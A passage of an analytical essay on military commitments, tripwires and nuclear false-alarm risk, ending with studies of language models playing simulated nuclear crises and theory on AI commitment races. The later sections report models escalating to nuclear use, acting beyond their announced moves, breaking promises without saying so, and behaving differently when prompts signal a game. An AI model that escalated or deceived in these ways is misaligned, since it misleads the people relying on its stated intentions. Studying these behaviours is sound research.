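Germany has gone furthest toward a permanent force, with its 45th Armored Brigade in Lithuania. The brigade should have about 2,000 soldiers and civilians by the end of 2026 and nearly 5,000 a year later, according to Daily Baltic's *Germany plans to move most brigade troops to Lithuania in 2027* (2026). Walsroder Zeitung's *Litauen* (2026) reported in September that the defense minister, Boris Pistorius, had ordered compulsory postings to fill it. In November the brigade and allied troops practiced crossing a defended river, according to Cazalet's *Tanks test the waters* (2026). Pistorius returned to Lithuania at the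 start of December to review preparations for the main move, ABC News reported in *Germany prepares to deploy almost 5,000 troops in Lithuania next year* (2026).

Until late 2027, the brigade will be more than a tripwire but less than the force that NATO has promised. A published schedule could give an opponent a reason to attack before the deployment is complete. Before 1914, German planners saw Belgium begin to enlarge its army from 180,000 to 250,000 men and knew this would make their plan harder to carry out. Russia would have less to gain from attacking early, because an attack on the 2,000 Germans already in Lithuania would still be an attack on Germany and its allies.

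Even a full brigade may not be enough to deter an attack. Stijnman (2026) argues in *Visibility, Vulnerability, and First-Mover Incentives* that drones, satellites and rapid targeting have made forward forces easy to find and destroy, so Russia might be tempted to strike first and seize territory quickly. Russian forces would be just as visible, but Stijnman expects NATO governments to hesitate to fire on them before an attack. He recommends dispersed, harder-to-detect forces with a limited human presence.

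Stijnman's warning applies more to the brigade's ability to defend territory than to its role as a tripwire. A surprise strike that killed hundreds of German soldiers would give Berlin the motive to fight that Schelling described. But if NATO hides its forces, it also has to make sure Russia knows they are there.

### Why these commitments are less dangerous than the plans of 1914

A tripwire is hard to reverse once the shooting starts, as mobilization was in 1914, but it differs from the more dangerous commitments in several ways.

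| Commitment | Did the opponent know about it? | What would set it off | Choice of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied garrison in West Berlin | Yes | An attack on the garrison | Open |
| German war plan of 1914 | Only partly; Germany kept the attack on Liège secret | Russian mobilization | Invasion through Belgium |
| SIOP-62 | Not its details | A presidential order, before or after a Soviet attack | Variations on one huge attack |
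| Perimeter | No | Signs of nuclear explosions and lost contact with leaders | Launch of the surviving missiles, or refusal by the crew |

A potential attacker can see a garrison and decide to leave it alone. The German plan of 1914 gave less warning. Reiter and Poast note that British planners had pointed out by 1911 that Germany might attack Liège by surprise, but Germany never clearly explained that its mobilization meant war. A small garrison also poses little threat of invasion, so the other side has no reason to attack out of fear. This advantage shrinks as the force grows. Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg expected Russia to condemn a permanent American base in Poland as a breach of its 1997 agreement with NATO, even though a single brigade could not conquer Russia.

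The trigger is also harder to mistake than a radar signal or the movement of reservists, because someone has to attack the soldiers. The main danger is that the ally provokes the attack, confident that its protector will have to fight. Reiter and Poast acknowledge this risk of entrapment and note that it applies to large deployments too. A local commander could also attack without orders, so it matters that the protector can choose its response. In October 1962 a Soviet crew killed an American pilot against Khrushchev's wishes, and Kennedy could wait. If American soldiers had died in Berlin, the president would have had some of the same freedom to hold back, and a Soviet leader might have gambled that he would.

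## How much can be inferred from a handful of crises?

The contrast between West Berlin's garrison and Germany's war plan rests on two cases, and much of the other evidence about military commitments also comes from a few crises. Most of these crises are famous because they ended in a great war or a narrow escape, so they are not a fair sample of what happens when states commit themselves early.

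### Choosing cases by how they ended

Historians have searched July 1914 for rigid plans because a war followed. Far fewer people study rigid plans from years when no war broke out. Suppose great powers go through 100 crises, at least one side has a rigid war plan in 90 of them, and a tenth of all crises end in war whether or not anyone has such a plan. A researcher who studies only the ten wars will find a rigid plan in about nine of them and may conclude that rigid plans are dangerous, although in this example they make no difference. To see the mistake, the researcher must also look at the 90 peaceful crises, about 81 of which involved a rigid plan too.

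Choosing cases by their outcome can change a study's conclusions. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes retested three well-regarded studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to their outcome, and the conclusions changed in all three.

Levy and Vasquez ask why war broke out in 1914 but not in the crises of 1905, 1908–09, 1911 and 1912–13. Europe already had hostile alliances and bitter rivalries during those crises, and German generals were already calling for preventive war. A good explanation therefore has to include something that had changed by 1914. The German war plan is one candidate, because the General Staff kept its plan for an eastern deployment through the earlier crises and dropped it in 1913. But by 1914 Russia had also decided to enlarge its army, an assassin had killed the Austrian heir, and Germany was urging Austria-Hungary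 on instead of holding it back. With only four peaceful crises and one war to compare, we can't tell which of these changes mattered.

### Cases that influence one another

A second case adds less evidence if it is connected to the first. Levy and Vasquez warn that scholars may use 1914 to form a theory and then to test it. Lieber says this has happened with the idea that war is more likely when attackers have the advantage. Other wars provide a better test. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon 1997) examines the idea over three and a half centuries.

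The crises are also connected, because leaders remember earlier ones. Kennedy had probably read Tuchman's account of 1914 before the Cuban missile crisis. If it made him more careful, Cuba is not an independent test of whether leaders lose control in a crisis. Estimates of nuclear risk can have the same problem. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, suggests using failures of deterrence before the nuclear age as data, and gives the start of the First World War as a possible example. An estimate that used 1914 as data could not count as separate confirmation of the lessons of 1914.

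False alarms can also share a cause. The same faulty chip caused NORAD's two false warnings of June 1980, which came three days apart. Officers had already seen the error once, so their calm response to the second warning is weak evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar one.

### How rare are preemptive wars?

Counting all wars rather than starting from the famous ones avoids some of these problems. In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter, who later co-wrote the study of tripwires, searched the wars between states since 1816 for preemptive ones and found three. The Carnegie Council lists them as the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967. Standard lists contain roughly 70 to 80 wars between states, so about 4 percent were preemptive. Lieber denies that Germany attacked in 1914 out of fear that its enemies would move first, so the true number may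 be lower.

Such a low number is evidence against the belief that wars often start because each side fears the other will attack. One reason may be that governments are seldom sure whether an opponent's preparations are offensive or defensive. Attacking first also does political damage. On 6 October 1973, Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, knew some hours in advance that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, but decided against striking first, largely to keep American support.

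However, we can't tell from the count how dangerous a strong incentive to strike first is without knowing how many crises gave a government such an incentive. If there were six, half of them ended in preemptive war, but if there were 300, only 1 percent did. There is no agreed list. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* points out that smaller first-strike advantages can also contribute to wars that nobody would classify as preemptive. The count also leaves out other ways for a commitment to cause a war, such as entrapment by an ally, and it gives the First World War, which killed millions, the same weight as the Six-Day War.

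### Would a flexible German plan have prevented the war?

When there are too few cases to compare, historians often imagine one case with a single thing changed. They might ask whether a flexible German plan, instead of a rigid one, would have prevented a general war in 1914. The answer depends on exactly how the plan would have differed. A plan for attacking Russia alone would not have prevented it, since it would still have meant war with Russia and probably with France. A plan that let the army mobilize and then wait is a better candidate, because it could have left time for Grey's mediation.

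The change must also be one that somebody could have made. Nobody could have written such a plan on 31 July 1914, but Moltke could have ordered one in 1913. It would have required a different strategy, perhaps the defense on both fronts that Schlieffen had tried in his last war game, because Moltke's own strategy rested on his belief that Germany had to beat France before Russia was ready.

If Russia had known that Germany had a new plan to stand on the defensive, it might have backed Serbia more boldly or felt less need to mobilize early. Either way, July 1914 would have been a different crisis, and the surviving documents would be a poor guide to it. The cleanest way to pose the question is therefore to assume that the new plan was secret and that everyone behaved as they really did until 31 July.

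Each later step needs its own evidence. Bethmann would have had to use the extra days to seek a settlement, Austria-Hungary would have had to accept it, and Russia would have had to stop its mobilization. If each step had a 60 percent chance once the one before it had happened, the chance of peace would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent. Someone who agrees with Copeland that Bethmann had already chosen war might give the first step only 5 percent, which leaves less than a 2 percent chance of peace. These figures are invented, but three steps that are each likely can still be unlikely to all happen. The evidence is best for the first step, since Bethmann did press Vienna on 30 July to settle, but there is less reason to be confident that Vienna would have agreed.

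Finally, other causes might have led to war anyway. Levy and Vasquez explain that an event is overdetermined if more than one set of causes was enough to produce it, so that removing one cause would not have prevented it. Most of the causes cited by people who call the First World War overdetermined had been in place for years, and if they were enough in 1914, they should have been enough in an earlier crisis. A flexible plan would therefore probably have improved the chances of peace, but the evidence does not show that it would have prevented the war.

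### Twenty false alarms and no war

Near misses seem to offer more data. Suppose that there have been 20 serious false alarms and that none of them led to war. If every alarm had the same chance *u* of causing a war, and the alarms were independent, the chance of 20 escapes in a row would be (1 − *u*)²⁰. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of *u* that makes this chance 5 percent:

- (1 − *u*)²⁰ = 0.05
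- *u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

We can therefore be fairly confident that the chance per alarm was below 14 percent. The probability of twenty escapes would be 82 percent if the chance per alarm was 1 percent and 36 percent if it was 5 percent, so we can barely distinguish between the two from this record. It would take about 300 harmless alarms to bring the upper bound down to 1 percent.

The bound is also a poor estimate of the danger. Someone who used 14 percent as the real chance, to be cautious, would predict a 95 percent probability of war within the next 20 alarms. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn against this in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. They recommend the Bayesian method, which starts with a prior (what one believed before seeing the data) and then updates it. Two common priors meant to express complete ignorance give different average chances per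 alarm, 4.5 percent and 2.4 percent. Winkler and colleagues therefore favor using other knowledge, such as how the warning systems and launch procedures work. With only 20 alarms, that knowledge may affect the answer more than the alarms do.

### Why the alarms do not add up

The calculation treats all alarms as alike, and the result depends heavily on what counts as one. Chatham House (2022) notes that experts disagree about what a near miss is and which historical cases qualify. In the 18 months from January 1979, American officers held 147 conferences on possible threats to North America, and four incidents led to a threat assessment conference. No war followed any of them. The upper bound on the chance of war per alarm is about 2 percent if we count the 147 conferences, but 53 percent if we count only the four incidents. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett,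 Baum and Hostetler, 2013) identifies only one false alarm that led a Russian or American leader to consider launching immediately, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. Counting only that alarm gives an upper bound of 95 percent, which rules out very little.

Averaging can also hide the dangerous cases. Suppose 19 alarms came in calm periods and had almost no chance of causing a war, while one came in a crisis and had a 30 percent chance. There would still be a 70 percent chance that all 20 ended peacefully. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably carried more than a tenth of all the nuclear risk between 1955 and 2021, although it made up only 0.13 percent of that time.

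The list of alarms is incomplete as well. According to Barrett and colleagues, NORAD has not released its false alarm rates since the mid-1980s. The public learned of the events aboard the submarine B-59 decades after the crisis, and most of what it knows about Soviet alarms comes from a few witnesses. Some of the missing incidents may have been more dangerous than the known ones, since governments have more reason to hide dangerous incidents.

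### Does survival bias the evidence?

If a false alarm had led to an all-out nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study the record. Some philosophers and scientists conclude that survivors will always underestimate such dangers, because the record they study can never include a final catastrophe. Thomas (2024) disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. If a researcher seeks out ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet, the fact that none has died of a heart attack is no evidence about the diet. But if the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them reached 100, that would be good evidence for it.

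Thomas argues that a species looking back on its own past is more like the second researcher. Worlds that survive do tend to have fewer dangerous events on record than the true rate would lead us to expect. But long survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and in Thomas's model the two effects cancel out. The argument is about events that could end all life. It should be even easier to accept for nuclear war, which would probably leave some people alive to record it.

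People who come through a crisis write its history and tend to credit their own skill, a more ordinary bias that is harder to dismiss. In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, Pelopidas (2017) finds that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons comes partly from failing to learn how much luck past crises involved. For 30 years, until they learned about the short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba, ExComm's members could describe the missile crisis as well managed.

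### An estimate of the risk of inadvertent nuclear war

Barrett and colleagues tried to improve on a simple count by breaking the path to war into steps. In their model, a false warning has to occur, officers have to pass it up to a leader, and the leader has to order a launch before anyone discovers the error. They gave each step a range of values and ran the model 10,000 times with different combinations.

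| Input | Values in the model | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a major U.S.–Russian crisis in a year | 0 to 6 percent, most likely 2 percent | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Threat assessment conferences | None or two a year | American figures for 1977 to 1983 |
| Chance that a leader launches on a serious warning | A wide range | A formula for events that have never happened |

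The average result was a 2 percent chance of inadvertent nuclear war each year. The median was 0.9 percent, and 90 percent of results lay between 0.02 and 7 percent. When the model allowed mistaken launches only during a crisis, the average fell to 1 percent and the 90 percent range to between 0.001 and 5 percent. About half of the average risk therefore depends on whether a leader would believe a warning outside a crisis, which can't be determined from data.

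Some of the inputs are weak. The table's figure of at most two threat assessment conferences a year conflicts with Odom's memorandum of June 1978, which recorded the third such conference that year. The formula for a leader's decision starts by treating every probability of launch from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Applied to the one known case, Yeltsin's in 1995, it gives an average chance of launch of one in three, although Yeltsin had good reasons to wait. Oddly, assuming fewer past false alarms raises the model's estimate of the danger from each one, because there is then less evidence that officers stop them.

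History is only a loose check on the result. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without such a war are compatible with any yearly chance up to 8 percent. They advise readers to focus more on ranges and trends than on particular values. For example, keeping each country's missile submarines far from the other's coasts, and making sure both sides knew it, cut the median risk from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year by giving leaders more time.

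Hellman reaches a similar figure of about 1 percent a year for nuclear war from all causes, and defends the use of near misses with the example of the Concorde. No passenger had died in a Concorde crash before July 2000, but its tires had failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. Anyone who studied these partial failures could have seen the danger. This is a good argument for studying near misses, but tire failures are common enough to measure, and nuclear crises are not. For the B-59 incident, Hellman suggests that the chance of nuclear use was around 25 percent, because one of two officers wanted to fire the torpedo. That figure is a guess, and the officer may only have been shouting in anger.

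The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) recommends asking narrower questions that engineers can collect data on, such as whether a communications link works as intended. Scouras, in *Reflections*, still sees some use in estimates of the overall risk. If careful experts' estimates vary this widely, nobody has good grounds to be sure that the risk is low.

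### When leaders reason from a single case

Political leaders rarely have time for any of this, so they tend to compare the crisis in front of them with one they remember. The historian Ernest May, in *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973), argued that American policymakers usually did this badly, taking the first comparison that came to mind without looking for others or asking where it failed to fit. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, President Truman thought of the 1930s, when the democracies had let Japan, Italy and Germany seize territory unopposed.

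Yuen Foong Khong tested whether such comparisons affect decisions or only help justify them. *Analogies at War* (1992), his study of the American decisions to escalate in Vietnam in 1965, concludes that they do affect decisions. The most influential comparison, with the Korean War, suggested that the United States could stop a communist attack from the north, but also that pushing too hard would bring China into the war. This helps explain why Johnson chose gradual escalation over heavier bombing. George Ball, the under secretary of state, objected that South Vietnam was much weaker politically than South Korea had been and that the war was partly an internal revolt, but he persuaded few of his colleagues.

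An analogy can also lead to a good decision for a poor reason. Even if Tuchman's book made Kennedy more patient, his success in 1962 does not show that the book was right about 1914.

### A rule for grading claims

Claims about commitments differ in strength, and the stronger ones need more than a vivid example.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| This mechanism can occur | One well-documented case | In June 1980 a command aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had ruled out an attack |
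| It influenced the outcome of a particular crisis | Documents for each step, and a counterfactual that survives objections | American troop numbers and Stalin's refusal to support an invasion in 1949 |
| It changes how likely war is | Many cases with and without it, including peaceful ones | Leeds's study of alliance treaties |
| It usually causes war | A full list of cases in which it was present, most of which ended in war | None |

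Historical cases can firmly establish that a mechanism can occur. With unusually good archives, they can also show that it influenced a particular crisis, though historians still dispute whether the German timetables did. Case studies alone cannot show how much a mechanism changes the likelihood of war, which requires comparing many cases. Researchers have done this for alliances, but too few states have had rigid war plans or automated retaliation to do the same for those. Even a correct general theory might not predict individual wars. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that wars typically result from things neither side can observe beforehand, such as the other's true resolve.

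The historical record does not support the claim that any mechanism usually causes war, and it can sometimes rule that claim out. Although it is uncertain how to count false alarms, most have plainly not led to war. Europe's elaborate mobilization plans also did not lead to war in the four crises before 1914.

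## Experiments with language models in simulated crises

Researchers can run a simulated crisis hundreds of times and change one thing at a time, which is impossible with a historical crisis such as July 1914. Since 2024, several groups have done this with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by having them play national leaders or advisers. The results are direct evidence of how those models behave in games, but only weak evidence about governments.

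In an early study, Rivera and co-authors (2024) had language models run eight simulated countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a war. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five models in that study were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation, sometimes nuclear. In another early study, Lamparth and co-authors (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with details of the scenario.

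The models in both studies are now several generations old, so their rates of escalation are weak evidence about current systems. Later experiments used newer models and added bluffing, deadlines and many repetitions of the same question. Those models mostly date from 2025 and early 2026, and AI companies have since replaced most of them.

### Payne's nuclear-crisis tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models lead two fictional nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose a real one,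 which could be different. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. (King's College London's announcement says models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 percent of scenarios, but the paper's figure is for use.) Strategic nuclear war, meaning attacks on the enemy's capital and cities, happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose something less drastic, but its move was escalated by a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a nuclear-level move with a more extreme one. No model picked any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

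GPT-5.2's actions matched its announcements 75 percent of the time, Claude's 72 percent and Gemini's 50 percent. Claude was reliable at low stakes, but at the level of nuclear threats and limited strikes, 70 percent of its actions went further than it had announced. The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that." GPT-5.2 made 241 of them and often failed to carry them out. Opponents de-escalated after only 27 percent of the 285 threats.

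Payne finds support in these simulations for Schelling's ideas about commitment, because the models often reasoned about credibility. But no player could bind itself, and according to the paper, each player saw its opponent's announcement only on the following turn, after both had moved. A model could build a reputation for carrying out threats, but unlike Schelling's speeding driver, it could not show its opponent, while there was still time to yield, that it was unable to stop.

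Payne also argues that credibility can speed up a conflict. Two copies of Claude, which rated each other as highly credible, reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. However, two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as credible but played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling. It is hard to conclude much about credibility from one game per pairing.

The lack of concessions is partly a result of the rules, because the scoring rewarded escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats against cities counted for less until one side had used a nuclear weapon. The models did not see the numbers behind the options, but they saw the territorial balance. A player that made concessions would fall further behind and get no credit for the lives it saved.

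### How much the setup matters

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less nuclear use when they asked for single recommendations instead of running whole games. They put 151 scenarios written by experts to eight models, including GPT-5.2, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, but threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent. This format is closer to how militaries already use such models, which is for advice, as Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

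Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, which explains part of the gap. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹), only half the rate Payne observed.

At the other extreme, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models the last move of a board game in which only their side had nuclear weapons and a launch won the game at once. GPT-5.2 launched almost every time, even when it was already winning.

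| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2 percent of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Play up to 40 turns against another model | 17 percent of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Play up to 12 to 20 turns | Every game |
| Touchent | Make the last move against an enemy that cannot retaliate | 93 to 100 percent of runs |

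No single number, then, describes how willing GPT-5.2 is to use nuclear weapons.

Small changes to the prompt, the text that tells a model what to do, can also change the model's choices. In Touchent's game, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40 percent of runs with an English prompt and in none with the same prompt in Japanese. Telling it to write out its reasoning in English raised the rate to 93 percent. Jensen and colleagues found that the country a model advised had a larger effect than added sentences about national survival and nuclear strikes. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. The added sentences raised the rate by 4 to 8 percentage points for three models and had no clear effect on the other five.

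Models often gave different answers to the same question. When Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, shuffling the order of the options, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A single run of a simulated crisis therefore doesn't reliably show what the same model would do in the next.

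In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. The deadline games also had different stories, which may have had more effect than the deadline did. In one, the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another, that defeat would mean the end of their government.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran 320 games in which players from four language models repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing. Any attack ended the game. Players scored highest for attacking alone, then for peace, then for a mutual attack, and lowest for being attacked while doing nothing. When players did not know how long the game would last, 65 percent of games ended in war. Adding a third player raised that rate to 81 percent, while letting two players exchange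 non-binding messages lowered it to 42.5 percent. When players knew that the game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in war. Game theory predicts this, because if both sides expect an attack in the last period, neither gains by holding back in the one before, and so on back to the start.

When a model must choose from a fixed list of actions, its choices may not show what it would otherwise do. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 14 of 24 about arms control. All 14 of those arms-control answers proposed some form of conditional cooperation. A list without such offers would also leave out the kind of bargain Kennedy made over the missiles in Turkey.

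Models also behave differently when there are signs that they are in a game. Several of Touchent's models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine played when the prompt called the scenario an academic game. That prompt also said the leadership expected to win, and did not mention civilians. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HarmBench*, found a similar effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. When the researchers presented the game as a realistic story about AI risks, both sides cooperated in 47 percent of cases. When they gave only the payoffs, models chose betrayal about 91 percent of the time.

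Cobben and colleagues also searched ten models' written reasoning for signs that a model had recognized a test and changed its behavior. They found such signs in only about 0.3 percent of samples. This is weak reassurance, since a prompt that reads like a game can affect a model's choice even if its written reasoning doesn't mention this.

### Comparison with human war games

Frequent nuclear use in simulations is not unique to language models. People in war games also know that nobody will die, and the American game of 1974 escalated to the use of 54 nuclear weapons. Designers' choices affect the results of human games too, as the German staff's rigged game of 1912 showed.

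Payne calls the models' nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards and suggests that they may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. That may be true, but Payne is comparing a game with real crises. A fairer test would have people play the same game under the same rules. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players. Lamparth and co-authors did compare models with people, but the models they used are now old.

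Researchers can run far more games with models than with people, but running one model a thousand times is closer to asking one person the same question a thousand times than to asking a thousand different leaders. The results therefore reveal more about that model than about crises in general.

### Promises and binding commitments

Models readily break promises that do not bind them. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told nine models what they had publicly announced they would do in six simple games, then let them choose privately. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6 percent of cases, usually without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. The researchers assigned the promises, so models might take promises they made themselves more seriously.

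How often a model breaks its commitments also depends heavily on the game and the round. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), a Llama model broke about 10 percent of its commitments in a game about sharing a common resource, but 98 percent in one about splitting a restaurant bill. A Claude model playing a game about contributing to a shared fund broke its commitment every time in the first round, but 8 percent of the time in the tenth.

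Cobben and colleagues came closest to testing a binding commitment. In scenarios structured like the game of Chicken, they told models that a binding agreement required the other side to swerve. Models often responded by going straight, and collisions rose from 6 to 38 percent. Non-binding messages raised collisions to 26 percent, although messages had reduced war in Chupilkin's game. One likely reason is that a promise of restraint is reassuring when the main danger is being attacked, but in Chicken it encourages the other side to go straight.

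These collisions could not have happened if the agreements had been binding. The researchers described the commitment in the prompt, but nothing in the game enforced it, so both sides could go straight while believing the other had to yield. The result shows that models exploit an opponent they believe is bound, but not whether they would bind themselves. The commitment was also to give way, whereas Schelling's is to stand firm.

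Other experiments include some of the missing features. In *CoopEval* (2026) and *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), models arrange contracts themselves, but to secure cooperation rather than to make threats. In one task in *M3-BENCH* (2026), each side pays a deposit that it loses if it breaks an agreement, so backing out is costly but still possible.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) shows that a designer can partly fix an agent's response to threats in advance. The aim was for an agent to respond to a threat to burn money exactly as it would to a threat to harm its owner, so that a threatener could threaten to burn money instead. Across 101 scenarios, retraining the model or guiding it through separate steps worked much better than simply instructing it. The retraining used GPT-3.5,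 a very old model. The designer makes the commitment here, and the experiments measured the agent's answers, not how a threatener would adapt.

None of these experiments varied whether a model could make an irreversible threat, so they provide no direct evidence on whether AI agents would rush into a commitment race.

### What a direct test would look like

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes a suitable structure, a "commitment game" in which each player first makes a commitment and then acts. Researchers could add such a first stage to a bargaining game that models already play. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), for example, two players each demand a share of 100 tokens and get nothing if their demands add up to more. The earlier division of 10 units, where incompatible demands cost each side 20,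 would work even better because a collision is worse than having no deal. Models would play it under four conditions:

| Condition | What a player can do before the final demands |
|---|---|
| Talk | Announce a demand and change it freely |
| Deposit | Announce a demand and pay a penalty to change it |
| Visible lock | Fix a demand permanently, with the other side informed at once |
| Hidden lock | Fix a demand permanently, with the other side informed only after it has chosen |

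Software outside the models would have to enforce the locks. Comparing talk with the visible lock would show the effect of being able to commit irrevocably, and comparing the visible lock with the hidden one would show how much of that effect depends on the other side knowing about the lock.

At first, the rival could be a simple program with a stated chance of having already locked in a demand for 7. In the earlier calculation, committing to 7 was better than waiting only if that chance was below 8 percent. At 2 percent, a player expects about 6.5 units from committing and 5 from waiting. At 20 percent, it expects 1.6 from committing and 4.6 from waiting, so a model that still commits does so too readily. Two models could then play each other while the researchers count collisions. In some games, the players would learn beforehand that the rival's minimum might rise after they had locked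 in a demand. If they committed as often as they did without this warning, they would be ignoring the risk of lock-in.

The test would need many more games than Payne's 21 or the 80 that Chupilkin ran for each condition. Researchers would need about 430 independent games per condition to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a collision rate of 5 percent from one of 10 percent. They would also have to vary the story, the language and the order of the options, which should include conditional offers. People should play some of the same games for real money, to show whether the models commit more hastily than humans.

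## Which lessons carry over from states to AI agents

No experiment has yet tested whether AI agents would rush to bind themselves, so the concern rests on theory and on comparison with states. Kokotajlo (2019) sets out the theory in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, a short post whose claims he calls strong but weakly held. He argues that agents gain by committing early and will therefore commit before they have thought enough.

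### The argument about commitment races

The argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent threatens anyone likely to give in and itself gives in to any credible threat, so Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can dictate terms. The order depends on what each agent knows rather than on clock time, so an agent loses if it already knows of its rival's commitment when it makes its own choice. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it studies the other, when it knows least about the consequences.

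Two agents can end up at war this way even if both mean to be fair. In Kokotajlo's example, each resolves to punish bullies, but they define bullying by different rules from bargaining theory. Suppose A and B have 10 units to divide and B has no use for more than 5. The Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the two gains, gives each of them 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, gives A about 6.7 and B about 3.3. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, A demands about 6.7 and B demands 5, which is more than the 10 units available, and each sees the other as the bully.

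The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in April 2026, gives a simpler case. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out. Schelling's example of bargaining by post has the same structure, with letters instead of software.

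The Center on Long-Term Risk also worries about commitments that rule out better ways of bargaining later. For example, a developer might forbid its AI to change its own values without human approval. That is a sensible precaution, but it could backfire if a war between AIs had left no humans to give approval. The AI could not adopt a surrogate goal, which would divert threats onto something harmless. The developer could have written an exception for that case, but only if it had thought of surrogate goals beforehand.

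### Would capable agents avoid the race?

People rarely make brutal threats or fight ruinous battles, so AIs may not either. Kokotajlo replies that a person cannot make a lifelong commitment at will, whereas an AI might only need to change its code. Some AIs may also be harder to retaliate against, or care less about their reputation. Preemptive wars between states have been rare, which gives the objection some support. In the original division of 10, an agent should commit to 7 only if it is at least 92 percent sure that its rival has not done so. Agents will therefore race to commit only if they are overconfident or would not lose much if both committed.

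Another reply is to refuse unfair offers just often enough to make them unprofitable. *Probabilistic Negotiation* attributes this rule to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. If one player proposes to keep $6 out of $10 and a refusal leaves both with nothing, the other player should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than the $5 they would get from an even split.

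In the division of 10, where each side loses 20 if a demand is refused, an agent can deter a demand for 7 by refusing it slightly more than 7.4 percent of the time. This corresponds to the risk of war at which deterrence begins in Schelling's brinkmanship. But when an agent following this policy faces a demand for 7, it can expect only about 1.3 units, compared with 3 from giving way. The policy is worthwhile only if it discourages such demands.

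DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), doubts that a policy of fairness would always influence a rival. It can do so only if the rival takes the policy into account when choosing its demand. A rival that wants to avoid being influenced may commit without looking at the policy, for the same reason that the fair agent does not adjust to its rival. DiGiovanni also points out that greater intelligence does not guarantee agreement. Two capable agents may have learned from different opponents and hold different expectations, and an AI may face a high-stakes negotiation long before it is as capable as it could be. He still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases.

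*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), is the most confident reply. It argues that there is no real time pressure, because an agent can think for as long as it likes if it commits before looking at the other agent's commitment. Since it knows the other agent is doing the same, it will pick a moderate demand and a graded penalty in case the demands overlap slightly.

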